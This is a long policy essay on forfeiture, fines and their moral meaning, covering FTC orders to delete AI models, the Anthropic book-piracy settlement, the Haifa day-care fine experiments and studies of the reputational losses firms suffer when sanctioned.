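Supporters of taking property without a conviction argue that leaders of criminal groups often keep the profits while little evidence links them to the crimes. Australia's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 dropped an earlier requirement that someone be guilty of an offence before the state could confiscate assets. Minson (2006), in *Civil Prudence, Sovereignty and Citizenship in the Justification of Civil Forfeiture*, explains that an owner who wants to keep the assets must now prove his case on the balance of probabilities. Critics object that the state is punishing people it has not convicted, and that if a court later convicts them, it ignores the confiscation when setting the sentence.

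In the United States, the government can bring a civil forfeiture case against the property itself. Minson's example is *United States of America v. One 1963 Cadillac Coupe de Ville*. Because the owner isn't the defendant, the owner's innocence has traditionally not mattered, though Congress gave innocent owners more protection in 2000.

A civil forfeiture case against a Cadillac may take a useful tool from a criminal, but it condemns nobody. The public can't share the resentment that Feinberg described until someone has shown that a person did wrong. Minson instead defends civil forfeiture by appealing to the state's duty to keep the peace and protect its citizens, and he explores the idea that the proceeds of crime are a civil debt to the state. Such a debt may justify taking the money, but people can owe debts without having done anything wrong, so the idea gives little support for using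 forfeiture to express blame.

The condemnation also becomes less credible when officials profit from it. Minson describes *Getting Square*, an Australian film in which a former bank fraudster learns that any assets officials find will go to the Crown rather than the bank. He complains that he has been left to do the officials' thieving for them. In Australia, forfeited assets at least go into general revenue, whereas American agencies can keep a share of what they seize. Where state law reserves the money for something else, such as drug treatment, local police can pass the case to a federal agency and receive part of the proceeds.

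O'Hear reports that state and local governments in the United States collected about $16 billion in fees, fines and forfeitures in 2019, and that hundreds of smaller jurisdictions get at least a fifth of their general revenue from such court-related charges. A police department that relies on this income would have to cut its budget if the offences stopped, much as a government that depends on tobacco tax would if people stopped smoking. People who lose their property therefore have reason to suspect that the department cares more about revenue than about the offence. Sending the money to victims, or at least away from the agency that seized it, would remove much of that suspicion.

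### Deleting AI models

When a regulator orders a company to delete an AI model, nobody receives money. Lawyers often call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, because a model built from unlawfully obtained data is a gain from the offence, like the money a factory saves by dumping waste illegally. A model can also be an instrument, if its owner would use it to do further harm.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, first used the remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected Facebook users' data by deception. The order covered "any algorithms or equations, that originated, in whole or in part, from" the data, as quoted by the law firm Mintz (2024). The company had already filed for bankruptcy, so the order was more useful as a precedent than as a deterrent to it.

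Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' photographs to develop facial recognition, was still in business when it settled with the FTC in January 2021. The settlement gave it ninety days to destroy any models or algorithms it had developed even partly from unlawfully collected data. If it had only had to delete the photographs, it would have kept most of what it had gained from them. One commissioner, quoted by Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, complained that the FTC had previously let violators keep technology that got much of its value from such data, and called the change "an important course correction".

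Later orders applied the same idea to other kinds of data. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from information it had collected from children through a weight-loss app, and to pay $1.5 million. In May 2023, as CyberScoop reported, the FTC proposed that Edmodo, an education technology company, delete any models it had developed using data from pupils as young as kindergarten age. Edmodo also agreed to a $6 million penalty, which the FTC suspended because the company couldn't pay. Deletion partly avoids this judgment-proof problem, since a company that can't pay a penalty can still delete its models.

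The FTC also proposed two settlements with Amazon in 2023, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Algorithm disgorgement* summarises. One required Ring, Amazon's security camera business, to delete algorithms and other products derived from customer videos that it had unlawfully reviewed. The other covered children's data, location data and voice recordings. At the end of that year, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete images from its facial recognition system and any algorithms it had built from them.

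More recently, the FTC appears to have become less willing to order deletion. In December 2025 it cancelled a 2024 order against the AI writing company Rytr because the case unduly burdened innovation, according to *What Businesses Offering AI Should Expect From The FTC* (Ensor and Feldman, 2026). On 30 March 2026 it announced a settlement with the dating service OkCupid, which the FTC alleged had given a third party the personal data of millions of users without permission. The settlement bars OkCupid from misrepresenting its privacy policies but, according to Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026), lacks the continuing compliance duties found in many earlier privacy orders.

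That day, FTC commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* also quotes him as leaving all options open, provided the remedy solves the problem.

Deletion followed in the OkCupid case anyway. Clarifai, a facial recognition company that received the photographs in 2014, certified to the FTC in April 2026 that it had deleted about three million of them, and said it had also deleted the models trained on them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos and the facial-recognition* (2026) reports that the settlement included no financial penalty and that the FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. Deleting a model ends its future use but doesn't recover what a company has already earned from it.

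### Payment and destruction in *Bartz v. Anthropic*

A private lawsuit led to both destruction and a far larger payment than any of these orders. Authors sued the AI company Anthropic for downloading pirated copies of their books from the online libraries Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training AI models on books was lawful, but building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion.

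Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), Anthropic has thirty days from final judgment to destroy the files it downloaded from the two libraries and any copies made from them. It must also certify in writing that it has done so. It may keep copies it scanned from printed books and any files the law requires it to preserve, and it doesn't have to delete any models. Anthropic stated in the agreement that none of the pirated material was in the data it used to train its commercially released language models.

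The agreement releases Anthropic from claims about its past use of the listed books, but expressly gives it no licence to download, scan or train on copyrighted works in future. Anthropic can also still be sued over anything its models produce. The payment is therefore not a price under the test that the Supreme Court applied to health insurance, because someone who pays it and then repeats the conduct is breaking the law again.

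The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (July 2026) gives the court's reasons for approving the settlement. The payment came to about $3,000 per book for some 482,000 books, four times the legal minimum of $750. One author asked the court to order the deletion of Anthropic's models, but the court held that this went beyond the settlement. IAPP's *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion* reports that the plaintiffs described the destruction of the files as one of their "critical victories". This suggests that they valued it for more than its effect on Anthropic's finances.

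The payment was probably much larger than what Anthropic saved through piracy. At $20 each, the listed books would have cost it less than $10 million, though piracy also saved it time. But the payment was small compared with the legal maximum for wilful infringement, which is $150,000 a book, or more than $72 billion in total. Several authors objected that $3,000 a book was too little. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reported that by early September a class member had filed a notice of appeal partly for that reason, and that law firms had filed two more over legal fees.

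### Where deletion falls short

The burden of deletion depends on what the model cost to build, which may have little to do with the harm. Suppose two companies use the same 10,000 stolen photographs. One trains a small face-matching program for $50,000, while the other adds the photographs to billions of others in a $100 million training run. If both have to delete any model built even partly from stolen data, the second company loses 2,000 times as much as the first. Yet the people in the photographs suffered the same wrong in both cases, and the second company gained almost nothing from the stolen photographs.

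This resembles the attempt to take all of Bajakajian's cash, but the ban on excessive fines may not help the company. O'Hear lists as an open question whether a payment must go to the government to count as a fine, and here nobody pays anything.

With dangerous AI capabilities, the more serious problem may be that forfeiture penalizes too little. If someone spends $20,000 adapting an existing model to help carry out cyberattacks, deleting it costs him $20,000, however much damage the attacks could do. If regulators find only one such model in four, his expected loss falls to $5,000. Deletion would then serve mainly to remove the means of attack, and fines or prison would have to provide the deterrence.

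The FTC's orders also depended on how companies obtained their data, but a developer can build a dangerous model entirely from data it obtained lawfully. To take such a model away, a government needs a rule about what the model can do. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission seek a model's withdrawal because of the risk it poses.

Deleting a general-purpose model also stops its lawful uses. A model that can help an attacker find flaws in software may also help hospitals fix them, and those hospitals would lose it through no fault of their own, as Tina Bennis lost her share of the car. A regulator could instead let the developer keep the model running while it trains a replacement without the offending data or ability. That would protect the users, but the danger would remain until the replacement was ready, and the developer would still have to pay for the retraining.

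Finally, a deletion order works only if officials can reach every copy. A court that seizes a truck can see that the offender no longer has it, but a company can copy a model in minutes, and a regulator can't easily check whether a certificate of deletion is true. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, people in many countries may already have downloaded them and would keep the dangerous capability even if the developer deleted its own copies.

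## Whether a charge weakens people's sense that an act is wrong

Critics of charges fear that people who pay a tax or a small fine will think they have bought permission and stop feeling that the act is wrong. Sandel's and Goodin's objections to pricing pollution rested partly on this prediction. Economists and psychologists call the effect crowding out, because the payment weakens a moral or social motive that had restrained people. An offender who has to surrender his gains or delete his model is unlikely to think he has bought permission.

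A charge also gives people a financial reason to stop, so it could either raise or lower the number who do the harmful act. Suppose 1,000 people could do something harmful, and 900 of them refrain because they think it is wrong, while the other 100 do it. If a charge deters 60 of those 100, but a tenth of the 900 decide that paying makes the act acceptable and start doing it, the number of people doing it rises from 100 to 130. If only a hundredth of the 900 change their minds, the number falls to 49.

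Measuring crowding out properly requires keeping the cost of the act the same and changing only what people take the payment to mean, which the most famous study of the subject did not do.

### Ten day-care centres in Haifa

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied parents who collected their children late from private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and the contract didn't specify what would happen if a parent came later. When one did, a teacher waited with the child as part of her job, for no extra pay. Parents rarely came after 4:30.

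Research assistants counted late arrivals at ten centres for twenty weeks in the first half of 1998. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres posted notice of a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came more than ten minutes late. The centres added the fine to the monthly bill of 1,400 shekels, and the money went to the owner, not the teacher who had waited. They cancelled the fine without explanation at the start of the seventeenth week.

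The fine was small but not trivial. A babysitter in Haifa earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so a parent who was half an hour late paid at least as much as a babysitter would have charged for that time. A parking fine was 75 shekels, and the fine for leaving dog mess on the pavement was 360 but was rarely enforced.

Before the fine, the six centres averaged 8 late arrivals a week each. Over the last eight weeks of the fine they averaged 18.5, and in the four weeks after it ended they averaged 18.7. At the four centres with no fine, the average fell gradually from 10 to about 8 over the same twenty weeks.

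Total late arrivals at the six centres fell from 47 to 39 in the first week of the fine, then rose every week for a month and reached 121.

Lateness rose more at every fined centre than at any centre without a fine. If the fine had no effect, choosing at random which centres to fine would produce that pattern only once in 210 times, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. But the evidence comes from only ten centres, all in one part of one city, and Gneezy and Rustichini had dropped two more because their records were incomplete.

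### A lesson in leniency or a favour turned into a purchase

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations, and only the second involves a weaker sense that lateness is wrong. The first is that the fine gave parents information. The contract didn't specify a penalty for lateness, so a parent who came late too often might have feared that the centre would eventually do something drastic, such as expelling the child. Parents could infer from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst that would happen.

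An invented example shows how this could work on a parent with no conscience. Suppose an extra half-hour at work is worth 25 shekels to him. He thinks one more late arrival has a 1 percent chance of getting his child expelled, and he would pay 5,000 shekels to avoid an expulsion. Being late costs him 50 shekels on average, so he leaves work on time. When the centre announces a fine of 10 shekels, he concludes that it doesn't expel anyone. Being late now costs him only the fine, so he stays at work. When the centre drops the fine, he still believes that it won't expel his child, so being late costs him nothing.

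Gneezy and Rustichini modelled this as a game between parents and two types of owner, a severe one who can expel a child and a mild one who can only fine. The parents don't know which type they face, so they keep their lateness just low enough that neither type would find it worthwhile to act. An owner who introduces a fine reveals that she is mild, so the parents are then as late as they like, even if she later withdraws the fine.

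The second explanation is that parents had seen the teacher's waiting as a favour they shouldn't abuse. The fine turned it into a service with a price, and people feel free to buy as much of a service as they like. This explanation, known as crowding out, is the one most people remember. It fits the last four weeks less well than the first explanation does, because the waiting was free again and should have become a favour again. To account for those weeks, Gneezy and Rustichini had to suggest a further social norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity". They admitted that needing three norms to explain three facts was not ideal.

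They also mentioned a possibility similar to Cooter's tipping point. A teacher who is already waiting for one child loses little by waiting for a second, so a parent who expects others to be late has less reason to hurry. The fine may have moved the centres from a state where few parents were late to one where many were.

Gneezy and Rustichini cited another of their experiments in support of the second explanation. They paid people a fixed 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test, and some people also received 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. Those who received 0.1 shekels did worse than everyone else, including the group offered nothing extra. The tiny payment seems to have made them treat the test as a badly paid job. But this experiment tested rewards rather than fines, and Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that the day-care data could not rule out either explanation.

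### The second day-care study

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein found the Haifa results hard to believe. In *Discussion of 'Behavioral Economics'* (2005), he criticised his colleagues for accepting "sexy" findings too readily and used the day-care study as his example. Econlib quotes him complaining that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he could not get permission to talk to the teachers.

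By then Gneezy and Rustichini had repeated the experiment with some changes that Rubinstein had suggested. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) covered ten centres over eighteen weeks, and the managers agreed that Rubinstein could telephone them. Six centres introduced a fine, again of 10 shekels, after about four weeks and cancelled it at the start of the sixteenth week. This time the researchers recorded how often each family was late, not just each centre's total.

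The second study confirms the main result. Lateness rose at the centres with the fine and stayed flat at the others. When the fine ended, lateness rose further at the centres that had charged it. This further rise was statistically significant, whereas in the first study it was too small to distinguish from chance. It suggests that the 10-shekel fine did deter a little lateness, once parents had learned that nothing worse would happen.

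The family records are harder to interpret. Families that were often late before the fine were still often late afterwards, and their lateness increased the most. If the fine had increased lateness mainly by easing the consciences of punctual parents, one might expect the punctual families to change most. But many of them may have had no reason to be late. The study is also a short note by the same two researchers on the same kind of day-care centre, so it provides little evidence about whether the effect extends to other settings.

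### Asking people what they would do

In *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (2020), Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues tested for the effect by turning the day-care study into a short written scenario. They gave it to people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each person read about one of two fines or about a measure that appealed to social norms. A second survey asked about reporting income for tax. Gneezy and Rustichini had suggested that a crackdown on tax evasion might fail to improve compliance for the same reason as the fine in Haifa.

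In both surveys, people said they would break the rule less often if there was a fine, and expected others to do the same. When the fine ended, their answers returned to their starting level. Metcalf and colleagues also asked about people's reasons and found very little sign that the fines had displaced moral or social concerns, although the social measure did affect people's answers. The fines also didn't change people's worries about unstated consequences in the way the first explanation predicts.

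A survey like this can't overturn the Haifa result. The respondents had no child waiting to be collected, and it's easy to tell a researcher that you would be on time. The survey may also capture only a first reaction, because people answering questions in a single sitting can't learn from experience what happens when they're late. In Haifa, late arrivals fell slightly in the first week of the fine and rose only as parents discovered over several weeks that the centre did nothing beyond charging it.

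The survey is better evidence about people's reasons, because the day-care records don't include any. If a fine immediately made people see lateness as something they were buying rather than a favour, some survey answers should have reflected that, but none did. This makes the favour explanation less convincing as a general rule, though parents may still have slowly learned how lenient the centres were. Neither study separates the effect of the fine's meaning from the effect of the money, because in both the fine made lateness more expensive and may also have changed how people saw it.

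### Changing the words and keeping the sum

Psychologists have come closer to isolating the effect of a payment's meaning by describing the same payment in different ways. In 2014 Kurz, Thomas and Fonseca invited students to an experiment and warned them that anyone more than fifteen minutes late would lose the £2 participation fee. Some students read that this was because latecomers caused large inconveniences. Others read that the money would compensate the project for the financial effects of their lateness. About 80 percent of the first group arrived on time, compared with 60 percent of the second. In a further study, people thought lateness was more of a moral failing when the fine sounded like punishment rather than compensation.

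The £2 was the same in both cases, so money can't explain the difference. But the notices may have differed in more than their moral message. The first said that latecomers would cause large inconveniences, while the second said that lateness "may hamper" the session. Some students may have concluded from the first notice that lateness did more harm.

Mulder and Van Dijk found a similar pattern among users of a public library. Some read that late fines paid for extra borrowing time, and others read that the fines were meant to discourage late returns. People who had returned books late felt guiltier than people who hadn't, but only if they had read that the fines were meant to discourage lateness. The study separates the effect of a fine's meaning from the effect of the money quite well, though it measured feelings and not whether people returned books sooner.

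Who receives the money may also matter. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, paid people in advance to do a tedious task. Anyone who broke the agreement kept the pay but left a partner with extra work. One version had no penalty. In the other two, anyone who broke the agreement owed the partner money, a small sum in one and a sum proportional to the extra work in the other. Average performance was the same in all three versions, but when breaking the agreement meant owing the partner money, people whom a separate test had classed as caring about others performed worse, and people who cared mainly about themselves performed better.

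In a fourth version, the payment went to the experimenter instead of the partner, and the people who cared about others now kept the agreement more often. Kornhauser and colleagues took this as proof that a payment crowds out moral motives when people can see it as an exchange. But this change also left the partner without compensation. Breaking an agreement does less harm when the partner is compensated, so a considerate person has a good reason to break it more readily in that case. The experiment usefully separates compensation from punishment, but it doesn't fully separate the payment's meaning from its effect on the partner.

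The result fits economists' theory of priced permission, in which a liability rule is supposed to make people comfortable with causing harm they have paid for. Whether that comfort is a moral failure depends on whether payment really leaves the victim as well off as before, which is plausible for an hour of dull work but not for an assault.

### Work or money for the same theft

Rizzolli and Tremewan (2018), in *Hard labor in the lab*, compared a fine with a non-monetary punishment. Subjects first earned €5 by moving 96 on-screen sliders to their exact midpoints. They then stated how much they would pay to avoid repeating the task, under a procedure that gave them a reason to answer honestly. After that, they could steal from another participant. Some of those convicted had to repeat the task, and the others paid a fine equal to the amount they had stated, so the two punishments should have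 been equally unpleasant for each person.

The researchers also varied the trial procedure. A lenient procedure acquitted more guilty people to protect the innocent, while a severe one convicted more guilty people but also more innocent ones. Fewer subjects stole when they faced the task under the severe procedure than under any of the other three combinations of sanction and procedure. Under the lenient procedure, the task deterred stealing no better than the fines did.

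This experiment matched the severity of its punishments more closely than any of the others, and Rizzolli and Tremewan thought the pattern was consistent with work and strict trials condemning theft more clearly than fines do. However, victims' total losses hardly differed between treatments, because the people who still stole under that combination took more. Subjects may also have misjudged how much they would hate repeating the task. Both punishments followed an act that the rules treated as an offence, so the experiment compares two sanctions rather than a sanction with a price.

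### Paying before and paying afterwards

Teixeira (2024), in *Fines vs. Fees*, compared two payments that differed only in their timing. He recruited 201 people online and let them take money from another participant over twenty rounds. In half of the rounds, there was no penalty. In the other half, taking any amount cost 100 points, worth 50 pence. One group had the points deducted after they took the money, as with a fine. The other had to agree to pay before they could take any money, as with a fee.

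The fee worked better than the fine, contrary to what we would expect if people treated an advance payment as permission. The proportion of decisions in which people took money fell from about 80 percent to 65 percent under the fee, and from about 81 percent to 75 percent under the fine. The average amount taken also fell significantly under the fee but not under the fine, although the difference between these two effects was only borderline significant.

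There was some crowding out under both. People who kept taking money despite the penalty took more than they had without it, even after Teixeira allowed for what the penalty cost them. The penalty made people think it less acceptable to take anything, but more acceptable to take a lot. Because the penalty was flat, they had no financial reason to stop at a little, like the factory that broke its limit and then discharged 100 tonnes. They also seem to have treated the penalty as a moral excuse for taking more.

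The experiment holds the money constant but doesn't test condemnation, because Teixeira called the payment a "price" in both groups and never used the words "fee" or "fine", to avoid influencing people. The fee group also had to answer a separate question about whether they wanted to pay, which may have made them stop and think. His measures of social norms did not explain why the fee did better. Still, he showed that asking for payment in advance doesn't automatically make people more willing to do harm.

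None of these experimenters compared a true prohibition with a lawful charge of the same cost. Some evidence suggests that people may follow a rule even when no penalty backs it. In experiments by Kimbrough and Vostroknutov that Teixeira cites, participants stopped at simulated red lights even though waiting cost them money. These participants resemble Hart's puzzled man, whom Schauer thought was rare, but they had little at stake.

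### Punishments, rewards and the size of the penalty

A government can also discourage an act by rewarding people who avoid it, but people seem less likely to see an act as wrong when avoiding it is rewarded than when doing it is punished. Mulder showed this in 2008 with a game in which people could keep money or give it to their group. She told some of them that punishments for selfish players were common in such games, and others that rewards for generous players were common. The people who heard about punishments gave more and saw the decision as more of a moral matter. Nobody was actually punished or rewarded, so this difference can only have come from what people inferred. In a second study, people judged a selfish player more harshly if they believed there was a punishment for selfishness.

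People also infer how serious an act is from the size of the penalty. In 2009 Mulder and colleagues found that a moderately large fine made people disapprove of uncooperative choices more than a small fine did. The 10-shekel fine in Haifa might also have failed because parents concluded from the amount that the centre didn't much mind. A larger fine both costs people more and signals stronger disapproval, so studies of behaviour alone can't separate the two effects. Mulder and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people for their moral opinion, which the fine gave them no financial reason to change.

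A penalty persuades people that an act is wrong only if they trust whoever imposes it. In one of the 2009 studies, students read that a student caught cheating in an exam would receive either a mild rebuke or expulsion from the exam, with expulsion from their course for a repeated offence. The harsher penalty increased disapproval of cheating only among students who trusted the university. Trust also matters for the police departments discussed earlier that depend on forfeited property for funding, because people who suspect that a penalty exists to raise money have little reason to treat it as a moral judgment.

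Very harsh penalties can weaken the belief that an act is wrong, as Depoorter and Vanneste found in 2005 with excessive penalties for copying music. Moral condemnation can also make people defensive if they already do what it condemns. In a study of overweight people, those who read a message treating obesity as a moral issue went on to eat less healthily than those who read that it wasn't one. A legislature that forbids something in order to condemn it therefore risks alienating the people it most wants to persuade.

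### Cigarette taxes and the campaigns around them

In all of these experiments, the payment came with little or no public debate, whereas a real tax on something harmful usually follows months of debate about whether the thing is harmful. In *Price Isn't Everything*, Rees-Jones and Rozema (2023) studied 150 changes in US state cigarette taxes between 1989 and 2009, most of them increases. They measured smoking among pregnant women, because birth certificates in most states recorded it month by month.

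They found that much else changed around the same time as the tax. States that changed their taxes had more newspaper headlines about cigarettes in the months before the change, and added more restrictions on where people could smoke, than states whose taxes stayed the same. Anti-smoking campaign spending and tobacco companies' political donations also seemed to rise, though the increases could have been due to chance.

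When Rees-Jones and Rozema allowed for these other changes, their estimate of the tax's own effect on smoking fell by roughly half. Smoking had also declined gradually before the tax took effect, with no sudden drop when the state announced or introduced it. Economists who attribute the whole decline to price have therefore probably overestimated how much people respond to it.

This counts against the idea that a tax must come across as permission. Smokers in these states were paying more for a lawful product while public debate turned against it, and they smoked less. But the study doesn't show that the tax itself conveyed a moral message. A ban on smoking at work makes smoking inconvenient whatever people think of it, and the same shift in opinion may have produced the headlines, the bans and the tax. Rees-Jones and Rozema had no random variation in any of these factors and did not claim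 to have measured the separate effect of each.

Household waste provides better evidence that a charge can strengthen a norm. Thøgersen found in 2008 that financial incentives increased recycling largely because people came to feel a stronger personal duty to recycle. If that is right, the incentives had the opposite effect on moral motivation from the one Sandel feared. But Thøgersen inferred the change in motivation from a statistical pattern, so the cause is less certain than it would be if the payments had been randomly assigned.

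### From late parents to grave harms

These findings suggest that a small fixed charge can increase the behaviour it is meant to reduce when courtesy or vague fears had been the main restraint, when people who pay can be sure they will face no other consequence, and when the money looks like compensation. The Haifa centres met the first two conditions and arguably the third. Even there, Gneezy and Rustichini accepted that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. They noted that American day-care centres often charge far more, in proportion to the delay, and seem to have few late parents.

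They nevertheless saw no reason to think the effect was limited to minor faults. Some evidence supports them. Teixeira recalls a 1997 study by Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, in which support for a nuclear waste store fell when the researchers added an offer of compensation. Money seems to have displaced a sense of duty even on a serious public question. But the people in that study were deciding whether to accept a burden, not whether to impose one on somebody else.

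Other evidence suggests that people with strong moral convictions respond less to incentives. In 2010 Kroneberg and colleagues found that costs and benefits influenced shoplifting and tax fraud only among people who didn't feel bound by the norms against them. A charge might then leave most people's refusal to commit grave crimes intact, since few of them refrain because of the penalty. However, the study covered acts that the law already condemned, so it didn't test whether people's norms would hold if they could pay for permission.

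The experiments don't establish whether a charge would weaken people's sense that a gravely harmful act is wrong. The thefts in the laboratory involved only a few euros or pounds, and were much less serious than helping someone make a biological weapon. A government can tolerate less doubt about this effect when the possible harm is greater. If a charge for late pick-ups makes one parent in a thousand stop feeling that lateness is wrong, a teacher waits a little longer. But one person who lost that sense of wrong because of a charge on a catastrophic act could do more harm than the charge prevented among everyone else.

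The two explanations of the Haifa result also imply different remedies. If parents had come to see lateness as a purchase, the centre should have described the fine as a punishment, or not introduced it at all. If they had learned that the centre was lenient, it could have kept the fine and announced that it would exclude families who were repeatedly late, much as regulators hold harsher measures in reserve in Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. A regulator can do both by calling the payment a penalty and making clear that harsher measures can follow. This is less certain to work on a company, because the managers who decide to break a rule usually don't pay the penalty themselves.

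## Whether companies treat fines as a cost of business

Companies build the most advanced AI models, and a company has no sense of right and wrong that a fine could strengthen or weaken. Any moral force a penalty has must therefore work through people. Managers may feel ashamed of breaking the law, staff may refuse to help, customers may leave, and investors may sell their shares.

Many people doubt that fines have this effect. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) quotes a 2009 article in The Times reporting that firms saw fines from Britain's financial regulator as "a footling expense, just another cost of doing business".

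Economists have tested whether companies treat fines as a cost of business by comparing the penalties a company pays with the fall in its stock market value when its misconduct becomes known. If the value falls by more than the penalties can explain, investors must expect the company to lose something else, such as customers or cheap credit. Economists call this extra loss reputational.

### Accounting fraud

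*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) covers all 585 cases that US federal authorities brought between 1978 and 2002 against firms for misrepresenting their accounts. On average, the firms lost 38 percent of their market value as the news came out.

Some of that fall only corrected an inflated price. Suppose a firm is worth $150 million but false accounts raise its market value to $165 million. When the truth comes out, its value should fall by $15 million even if nobody fines the firm or trusts it any less. Karpoff and colleagues estimated this correction from the assets that each firm later wrote off, and then calculated

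reputational loss = total loss − fines − lawsuit settlements − correction

The 384 firms with enough data lost $152.5 billion in total. Fines accounted for $5.0 billion, settlements with shareholders for $8.6 billion and the correction for $37.4 billion. The remaining $101.5 billion, about two-thirds of the total, was the reputational loss. It was about 7.5 times the fines and settlements together, and about 20 times the fines alone.

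These firms clearly lost far more than their fines. But the reputational loss is the part of the total loss that the other estimates don't explain, so it includes the time managers spent on the investigation, the cost of new controls and any error in estimating the correction. It also reflects distrust more than condemnation. A bank that charges more to lend to a firm with false accounts is protecting its money, and its loan officers may not feel indignant.

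### British financial firms

American cases often take years and reach the public in stages, which makes it hard to know when investors learned of the misconduct. In the period Armour and colleagues studied, British regulators normally made a single announcement at the end of the case, giving the fine and any compensation. The researchers started with 341 cases from 2001 to 2011 and kept the 40 that involved listed companies and for which they found no earlier leak or other news that might have moved the share price.

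Over the three days around the announcement, the companies' shares fell by an average of 1.68 percent more than expected from market movements. Fines came to 0.15 percent of a company's value and compensation to 0.12 percent, which left a reputational loss of 1.41 percent. That is about nine times the fine, or five times the fine and compensation together.

The result depended heavily on who the victims were. In 26 cases the company had wronged its own customers or investors. The insurer Abbey Life, for example, paid a £1 million fine and £140 million in compensation for mis-selling policies linked to mortgages. The average reputational loss in these cases was 2.31 percent. In the other 14 cases the company had harmed outsiders. Several banks, for example, had poor controls against money laundering, and Deutsche Bank had traded in another company's shares in a way that moved their price.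 In this group, share prices didn't fall on average.

The difference in fines can't explain this, because the average fine was higher when the victims were outsiders. Across all the cases, reputational losses were unrelated to the amount the company paid. Armour and colleagues also checked whether investors were only allowing for the profits a company would lose by stopping the misconduct. If so, share prices should have fallen further after mis-selling, which brings in money, than after failures to protect customers' data, which usually don't. They found no such difference.

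Forty cases is a small sample. When Armour and colleagues added back most of the cases they had excluded, bringing the total to 80, the average fall in share price shrank to 0.92 percent and was statistically significant on only one of their two tests. As before, shares fell only when customers or investors were the victims.

### Polluters

Most victims of pollution are outsiders too. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental laws lost market value roughly equal to their legal penalties.

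The asset manager Mirova's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* summarises a study of 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Share prices fell by an average of 1.69 percent when the press first reported an allegation. For the 148 violations with data on penalties, fines and clean-up costs averaged 2.26 percent of the company's value, while the fall in the share price averaged 0.62 percent. Investors may have already known about some of the cases that newspapers first reported at settlement. Excluding those cases, about a fifth of the loss was reputational, but this was too small to distinguish from zero.

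Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) repeated the analysis in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* and confirmed the result. In more recent data, share prices fell by less when violations came to light, and there was again no significant reputational loss on average.

An earlier working paper, Karpoff, Lott and Rankine's *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (1999), explains why with an example much like the factory on the river. If an electroplating company dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer, people who fish downstream lose their catch. The company's customers have no direct reason to leave, because the harm falls on other people and the plating is as good as before.

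### Setting fines when the victims are outsiders

The prospect of losing its reputation can also deter a firm, so economists would subtract that loss from the fine their formula recommends. In the earlier example of illegal dumping, that fine was $4 million. If customers' distrust would cost the firm $3 million once it was caught, a $1 million fine is enough. If the victims are strangers and the firm loses no reputation, the fine must be the full $4 million.

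In a column for the economics site VoxEU, Armour, Mayer and Polo concluded that penalties should be much greater when a firm harms outsiders than when it harms its customers or investors. British regulators had done roughly the opposite. Including compensation, firms paid 0.31 percent of their value for harming customers or investors and 0.19 percent for harming outsiders. According to the column, later fines on banks for rigging interest rates and currency markets were far larger.

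Fines for foreign bribery, another offence that mostly harms outsiders, may also be too low. The Regulatory Review's *Self-Deception and Regulatory Compliance* cites an estimate that American penalties are a ninth of what they should be, given current rates of detection.

Some firms can also pass on the cost of a violation to their customers. *Environmental Violations in the Power Sector* (2024) found that when power companies broke environmental rules, consumers bore a cost through electricity prices, while the companies' operating income was unaffected. Competition reduced the burden on consumers. An AI company whose customers can easily switch to a rival should therefore find it harder to pass on a fine than a local electricity supplier.

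Most victims of an attack carried out with an AI model would have no dealings with the company that developed it. A hospital that loses its records to hackers, for example, may never have bought anything from that company. If investors treat such attacks as they have treated pollution, the company's penalty will have to come almost entirely from the law.

There are reasons to expect a somewhat stronger reaction. A business that gives an AI company access to its own files might conclude that a developer careless about attackers is also careless about its customers. Mirova suggests that social media and sustainable investing may have made reputation matter more since 2000, although Brady and colleagues found no sign of this for pollution in the newer data they examined.

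### The compliance trap

Regulators can try to condemn misconduct that customers and investors don't. The legal scholar Christine Parker studied such an attempt by the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, which enforces cartel law. In *The "Compliance" Trap* (2006), she argued that penalties alone often fail to commit businesses to obeying the law, because they don't address whether managers think the conduct is wrong. A regulator can do better by combining penalties with moral criticism, as in Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. This may also help with Coffee's deterrence trap, in which no fine the company could pay is large enough to deter it.

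Regulators face what Parker called the compliance trap when their moral view of an offence lacks political support, as Parker thought it did for cartels in Australia. Managers who don't accept that they did anything seriously wrong see the regulator's criticism as unfair, and their resentment makes them less willing to comply in the long run. Large companies may also lobby to weaken the regulator. To avoid a fight, most regulators then enforce the law softly, and so ineffectively.

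The Australian commission met strong opposition. In a later article with a colleague, Parker reports that complaints from business led the federal government to order an independent review of the competition law and how the commission had applied it. The complaints may also explain why the government offered the commission's chairman, Allan Fels, a shorter second term.

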